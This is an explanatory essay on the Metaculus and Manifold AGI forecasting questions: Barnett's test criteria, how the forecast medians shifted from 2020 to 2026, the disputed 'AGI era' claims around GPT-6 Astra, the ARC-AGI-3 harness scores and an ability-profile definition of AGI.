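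So Astra may well be able to meet the clause already. To prove it, someone would need to publish a complete run with the game clock, the harness and a record of every room. A stricter Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), allows less than 30 minutes.

### The "general AI" question

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher and forecaster, wrote a harder question in August 2020. Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised*, where people bet on the answer, copies its criteria.

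| Task | What the system must do | Standing in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial Turing test | Reliably pass a two-hour test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio files | No known test of this length and kind |
| Model car | Assemble a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4 from about 2021, or an equivalent, autonomously and from human-readable instructions | No known demonstration |
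| MMLU | Average at least 90% across all subjects; the older text also requires at least 75% in every subject | Average reached in 2024; the older floor unconfirmed |
| APPS | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems with a single answer to each | No known score at this level; very likely within reach |

Here the tasks need only be possible for "at least some humans". Barnett also added a third way to settle the question, which lets the author and two experts declare that a system qualifies without a demonstration or a developer's statement. *When will the first general AI system be devised* was still open in December 2026.

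A developer can't resolve the question just by announcing AGI. Metaculus would need a statement that the system can pass these four tasks, including building the car. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought "we're there". As AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out, neither named a definition or a test.

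### The long Turing test and the model car

Judges in Barnett's Turing test are told to ask difficult questions that favour humans and to unmask the machine. They have two hours, eight times as long as the longest games in Jones and Bergen's experiments. They can also send a photograph and ask what is funny about it, or a recording and ask who sounds annoyed.

One successful demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed, but the system must also pass "reliably", and the question gives no percentage. A trader on Manifold's *AGI When?* wondered whether a committee would accept two judges out of three or want more data. Metaculus has a separate question on the Turing test alone, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), which was still open in October 2025. For the Turing test, AGI Society's comparison of Astra with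 proposed tests of intelligence lists only evidence from earlier GPT models.

Ordinary commercial models also have a handicap that has little to do with intelligence. Companies train them to refuse certain requests, so a judge could ask how to make a chemical weapon and recognise a chatbot by its standard refusal. A company would have to build or adapt a system for the test, and it might see little benefit in making one that passes for human.

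The car is a large kit that hobbyists assemble from many small parts. The robot may have any arms and grippers, but it has to work from the same kind of instructions as a person. This rules out an assembly-line robot that repeats movements an engineer has programmed, and the word "autonomously" rules out teleoperation. Robots still find it difficult to fold towels in strangers' homes, and small screws leave less room for error. A single success would satisfy the clause, even after many failed attempts.

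### MMLU and APPS

MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2020, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. Ånestrand (2025), in *Forecasting AGI*, gave GPT-4o's score as 88.7%, just below the threshold. OpenAI had already reported in September 2024 that its reasoning model o1 scored 92.3%.

The requirement has become easier. In February 2025, Ånestrand still quoted the rule that a system must score at least 75% in every subject. By 26 February 2026, Metaculus required only the 90% average. A model that scored 91% in 56 subjects and 40% in the last would average 90.1%, so it would fail the old version and pass the new one. There is a good case for the change, because MMLU's answer key contains errors, especially in subjects such as virology, and a model could score below 75% in a subject by answering correctly. But under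 the old rule, a system with a serious weakness in one subject could not pass on a high average alone, which seems relevant to a question about generality.

APPS is a set of programming problems, also collected by Hendrycks and colleagues. Under the clause, a program counts only if it passes every check for its problem, and the system gets one attempt per problem. Ånestrand found a score of 22% for GPT-4 and guessed that OpenAI's later o3 would exceed 50%. He noted that most of the best models had never been tested on it.

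That guess is now out of date, since AI systems routinely complete much longer programming projects. A formal pass could still be difficult, because if more than 10% of the problems have faulty checks, even a perfect programmer can't reach 90% without guessing what those checks expect. Developers have also moved on to harder benchmarks and have little reason to publish a score on this one.

### One system for all the tasks

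Both questions require a single unified system that can, for instance, explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe its progress while it plays the game or builds the car. This requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs, a shortcut that was also open to teams attempting Nilsson's list of jobs.

This clause matters for Mollick's count because he credited the three tasks to three different models. Even if he was right about every score, no single system had done all three. AGI Society similarly doesn't credit Astra with discovering OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, because an unreleased OpenAI model found it and Astra helped to verify it.

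The clause is weaker than it looks, because a developer could satisfy it by training one language model further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. The result would be a single network that could talk about all three, even if the extra training did not help it learn a fourth task. The clause is also vague about robots. Many robots use a language model to plan and a separate network to control their movements, and Metaculus would have to decide whether such a pair is integrated enough.

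### Why the whole question lags behind its parts

A question with four conditions resolves only when a system has met all four. Suppose each condition has an 80% chance of being met by some date. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all four are met is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If they are always met or missed together, the chance is 80%. It could be as low as 20% if a system that failed one condition always met the other three.

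The true figure for these questions is probably between 41% and 80%, because progress in language models helps with several tasks at once. But building the car also depends on progress in robotics. If a system had a 95% chance of passing Barnett's other three tasks together and an independent 50% chance of building the car, its chance of passing all four would be 47.5%.

This also affects median dates. If four conditions are independent and equally likely, the probability of meeting all of them reaches 50% only when each reaches about 84%. A forecaster could therefore give each condition better-than-even odds of being met by 2028 and, without contradiction, give a later median date for the whole question.

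Someone also has to run the tests, or a developer has to vouch for the result. If that also has an independent 80% chance, the 41% drops to 33%. Getting the tests run may now be the main obstacle for the weak question, since a convincing pass would require one system to face expert judges recruited for a discontinued contest, take an old school exam from photographs and complete a documented run of a 1984 video game.

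## Moving forecasts and the dispute over what the tests show, 2020 to 2026

In early 2020, forecasters on Metaculus expected a weakly general AI in about 30 years, and by October 2026 they expected one in about ten months. The oldest figures below come from The Decoder's 2023 news report *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Those for October 2022 come from Rose Hadshar's analysis of a forecasting tournament that closed that month, and the rest come from Metaculus.

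| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | question not yet written | The Decoder, 2023 |
| About 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder, 2023 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder, 2023 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony Aguirre's question page |
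| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |
| 6 December 2026 | no figure | 15 April 2030 | Metaculus |

The medians don't show how uncertain the forecasts are. In October 2026, the middle half of the probability for the arrival of general AI ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

### What moved the dates

The Decoder attributed the early fall to advances in language models, which must explain most of it. But the weak question also grew from about 20 forecasters to 747 by the time of the report, so some of the movement came from new people with different views.

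The change over the next three years is harder to explain. AI improved greatly between 2023 and June 2026, yet the median forecast date for the weak question moved later by almost two and a half years. Some forecasters may have read the criteria more strictly, or noticed that nobody was running the tests.

Part of the delay may also come from the passage of time alone. Suppose a forecaster thinks that success is equally likely in every month to come, with even odds that it takes less than two years. If nothing happens, the forecaster will say "two years from now" again next year without having changed their mind. The median for the weak question followed this pattern closely between October 2025 and June 2026, moving back by 250 days in 233 days.

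Both medians then moved earlier between June and October 2026, the weak question's by nearly ten months and the general question's by more than two years. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during that period. Astra did well on unfamiliar games, which bears directly on the weak question, but its release included no demonstration of a robot building a model car. Forecasters could reasonably have expected better language models to speed up robotics. They could also have been forecasting their own idea of AGI instead of applying the questions' criteria.

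Some evidence supports the second explanation. Metaculus lists factors that its users think could change the date for general AI, including an AI funding crash, a war over Taiwan and delays in connecting data centres to the grid. None of the top factors involves robots, the car or any of the exams.

The lower end of the October range for the weak question was 23 September 2026, a month before the date of the page, so forecasters together gave about a 25% chance to dates that had already passed. Forecasts that nobody had updated could explain some of this. But Metaculus backdates a pass to the day someone first described the system in public, so forecasters may also have been predicting that it would eventually accept a system already on the market, which would be a forecast about a committee's decision more than about AI.

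Forecasts also depend on who makes them. The tournament that Hadshar describes, run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, asked about a system that could pass nearly the same tests as Barnett's general question, with Montezuma's Revenge in place of the model car. The superforecasters, people with strong records in previous tournaments, gave a median of 2060, and the experts gave 2046. Both dates were later than Metaculus's median of 2040 on the same day for the version with the car, even though removing the robot should have made the date earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that Metaculus may attract people who already expect AI to advance quickly, or at least that it may have some similar selection effect. The groups were also not fully independent, since one tournament team cited the Metaculus forecast as a reason to expect AGI sooner.

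So the fall of more than 20 years since 2020 is good evidence that AI has progressed faster than forecasters expected, but a shift of a year or two could come from any of these causes.

### The case for writing the test down first

People can agree about everything AI will do in the next few years and still disagree about when AGI will arrive. *Barnettian AGI*, a discussion of standard definitions, gives the example of one person who says that AGI will never exist and another who says that it already does, because Google DeepMind's 2022 system Gato could perform many different tasks. These two people might still predict the same date for when a system will pass a particular test.

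A public test also lets people check forecasts, which they couldn't do with a prediction that AI would soon be "human-like". The median forecast for the weak question was January 2026, and that month passed without any system resolving it. Everyone can see that the forecast missed, but one miss doesn't discredit the forecasters, because they had put half of their probability on later dates.

The criteria also guard against people later raising or lowering the standard for AGI. The Decoder mentions the "AI effect", described by the computer scientist Larry Tesler, in which people call something intelligence only until a computer can do it. A company with a product to sell is tempted to do the opposite and call it intelligent too soon. Metaculus has loosened its criteria once, by dropping the minimum score for each MMLU subject, but anyone can compare the two versions and dispute the change.

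### Four objections

A system can pass a test without being general, and chess is the usual example. According to MIRI, the mathematician I. J. Good still thought in 1976 that a program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace" of machine ultra-intelligence. Newell and his colleagues, often quoted for their high hopes of chess, had been more careful. They warned that a program might play excellent chess through a trick as different from human thought as a wheel is from a leg, and so reveal little about the mind. The same worry applies to self-driving cars that rely on detailed maps and to a single language model trained just for the four Metaculus tasks.

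Defenders reply that the four tasks are too varied for one trick to cover them all, and that nobody seems to have trained a model in this way. The variety helps, but the adversarial Turing test is the main safeguard, because a judge can ask for a fifth task that the developer never thought of. If Metaculus accepted an easy Turing test, the objection would be hard to answer.

**A capable system can fail a test for incidental reasons.** It might be unable to grip a small screw, it might refuse a judge's request for safety reasons, or its makers might see no point in reviving a defunct contest. 80,000 Hours considers Metaculus's general AI question too strict because it requires robotics, since an AI could do remote jobs or help with science long before it could assemble a car.

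One reply is that building things by hand is part of what people can do, so a definition of AGI may fairly include it. Another is that a late pass does little harm if everyone treats the date as the latest point by which AGI will have arrived. The second reply would hold if the tests' only fault were strictness, but 80,000 Hours also finds the general question too lenient, because it includes no long projects or original science. If both criticisms are right, AGI could come before or after the date on which Metaculus settles the question.

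**Tests made for people don't measure abilities that people are assumed to have.** In *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, Davis contrasts a New York school exam question about what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts with the question of whether you can fold a watermelon. A program might answer the first correctly but not the second. Examiners don't ask about folding watermelons because every pupil knows the answer. Exams also don't reward a candidate for answering "I don't know", although knowing when to say it is essential in most jobs.

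Davis was writing in the days of GPT-3. Current models can handle the watermelon example, but they have other gaps. An examiner can assume that a person who passes an exam will remember tomorrow what they learned today, but this is far from certain with a language model. A test can cover the missing abilities only if someone thinks of them first, and an adversarial judge is more likely to find them than someone writing a fixed list.

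**Passing the tests is weak evidence of economic effects or danger.** According to 80,000 Hours, a system could easily satisfy the general question and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament seem to have agreed. They gave even odds that a system would pass the four tests by 2060. In a later survey, which defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform society as profoundly, they put the chance of AGI by 2070 at only 13%. The comparison is rough, because the survey offered no reward for accuracy and more people answered it, but the gap is large.

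Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that it could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Neither Metaculus question had resolved by then, so a government that waited for one of them to resolve before worrying about cyberattacks would have waited too long.

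Defenders can answer that the tests were never meant to measure consequences, which need separate questions. That division is sensible, and Metaculus has many such questions, although newspapers quote the date for AGI far more often. In October 2026, its forecasters expected superintelligence to arrive a median of 28 months after weak AGI, with a range from about 8 months to almost 10 years. The width of that range supports the objection, because it suggests that even regular forecasters can say little about what would follow a pass.

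### Barnett's replacement question

Barnett himself no longer recommends the wording of the general question. Replying to a post that had adopted it as a definition, he said that it was out of date and that he had written a clearer and more thorough one. The new question, which opened in July 2022, drops the car, the exams and the programming problems, and keeps only a Turing test. *Barnettian AGI* includes the full rules:

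- **Long:** the AI talks with the judges for at least two hours without a break.
- **Informed:** all the judges, and all the people competing against the AI, are experts on current AI systems and how they fail.
- **Adversarial:** the judges try their best to unmask the AI, and the human competitors try their best to show that they are human.
- **Passing:** at least half the judges rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human competitors.

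With five human competitors, the AI passes if at least half the judges name one of the humans as the most likely impostor. This fixes a fault in the Loebner contest, where a perfect imitation could easily lose by bad luck. If four judges can only guess, each has a five in six chance of wrongly naming a human, so the AI passes 98% of the time. Under the more generous reading of the Loebner rule, it would win 69% of the time.

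The pass mark is fairly low, though. The AI would still pass if half of the experts correctly picked it out, three times as many as would do so by guessing. The test is hard because of the two hours of expert questioning. A judge can ask for a proof, a program or a summary of something said 90 minutes earlier, so Barnett lost little by dropping the separate exams. But he also dropped any test of a robot, and the old complaint that the machine must lie to win still applies.

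In October 2025, Metaculus showed a median of May 2029 for this question, about four years before the general one. The general question's requirement to assemble a model car probably explains some of that gap. But only 175 people had forecast on this question, compared with about 1,800 on the older one, so most forecasters have stayed with wording that its author has abandoned.

### September 2026 and the "AGI era"

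OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that people might look back and decide that AGI had arrived "about this time", perhaps with this model. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" but did not formally declare that AGI had arrived. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reports that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

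OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which resembles Nilsson's employment test. Brockman didn't offer a count of jobs. His best argument, as Franzen (2026) reported it in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, was that software already has an interface built for a general-purpose intelligence, the human user. Astra can use the same screen, mouse and keyboard, so nobody has to write a special connection for each program. This is a real step towards generality, but it covers only work on a computer, and Astra scored 72.6% on one set of computer tasks by OpenAI's own figure.

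Critics disputed the claim on several grounds. Siegler thought that AGI had become a marketing term. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called it much the same thing, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). In the same article, the AI researcher Toby Walsh was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to OpenAI's definition. She asked why intelligence should be defined by what is economically valuable, which depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward.

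Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model a genuine advance but expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, wanted to see Astra attempt the ten tasks in his 2024 bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. As with the Metaculus criteria, the tasks were agreed before the model was tested.

The Metaculus questions stayed open throughout. This showed their practical value, since Brockman's enthusiasm could move the forecasts but could not settle the questions. It also showed their limits, because their remaining open did not indicate whether Astra had failed the tests or never taken them.

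### One model, two scores

Much of the excitement rested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games on which Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. The model also did different amounts of reasoning in those two runs. ARC Prize reported that at the same "high" reasoning setting, Astra scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. Even with reasoning turned off, it scored 96.7% with OpenAI's harness, far above its score with the standard harness at any setting.

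The standard harness gives every company's model the same basic interface and keeps only the notes the model writes. OpenAI's harness also keeps the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. The best run cost about $19,000 with OpenAI's harness and $26,000 with the standard one.

OpenAI's harness is arguably closer to the conditions under which ARC Prize tested people, because a person playing these games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard harness, and that only a shared interface allows a fair comparison between models. It now publishes scores from both harnesses.

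Many reports misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9%, which did not use the standard harness, with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored using it. Constantin (2026) pointed this out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* and admitted that The Next Web, which published the article, had made the same comparison. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still remarkable.

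If a forecasting question had required 90% on ARC-AGI-3 without naming a harness, Astra would have passed with one harness and failed with another. The Montezuma's Revenge clause doesn't name a harness either. When ARC Prize launched the ARC-AGI-3 games, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it couldn't be accused of changing its standard when it later declined to call Astra AGI. Its reason was that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals.

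### Scoring ten abilities instead

The main alternative to testing an AI on a list of feats is to profile its abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and strength of its mental abilities. Dan Hendrycks also led the work on MMLU and APPS, and Marcus is one of his co-authors on this paper.

"A Definition of AGI" takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by giving people many different tests and working out which scores rise and fall together. An AI can earn up to 10 points for each of ten broad abilities, and a total of 100 means AGI. The paper describes the tasks for each ability and gives examples, but it doesn't supply a fixed exam. Anyone can grade an AI, using the best tests available at the time and rewording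 questions that the model may have seen in training.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately and fluently | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
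| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The paper's scores stop at GPT-5, so they don't cover the models of 2026. The most interesting result is the zeros for long-term memory, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia because a model has to learn its user's situation afresh in each conversation. Developers work around this by letting the model reread a huge amount of text each time, which the paper treats as an inefficient substitute that hides the weakness. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that memory, or a substitute for it, still makes a great difference.

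This approach answers some of the objections to the Metaculus tests. The definition excludes physical skills, so a system can't fail because of a robot's clumsy hands. It also excludes economic effects, on the grounds that a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define several dangerous kinds of AI, including one that could create new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and note that such systems could arrive before or after AGI.

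The total score is the weakest part, because equal weights make speed count as much as reasoning, and adding the scores lets strength in one area make up for a complete absence in another. Yet the paper also compares the mind to an engine limited by its worst component. If the lowest score decided the result, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero. The paper concedes that the weights are a matter of choice and that a system with 90 points but no long-term memory would be badly impaired, so it recommends publishing the whole profile of scores.

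Davis's warning about human tests applies here too. The theory is based on differences between people, so it can miss an ability that everyone shares equally. The list could therefore omit something so basic to human thought that no psychologist needed to measure it. Hendrycks and colleagues include very simple tasks, such as saying what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

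The paper's method would also be awkward for a forecasting site, because it allows for the possibility that different graders may reach different scores and leaves readers to judge which is reasonable. That is fine for a diagnosis, but Metaculus would need someone to decide whether a system had reached AGI if one grader gave it 97 points and another gave it 100.
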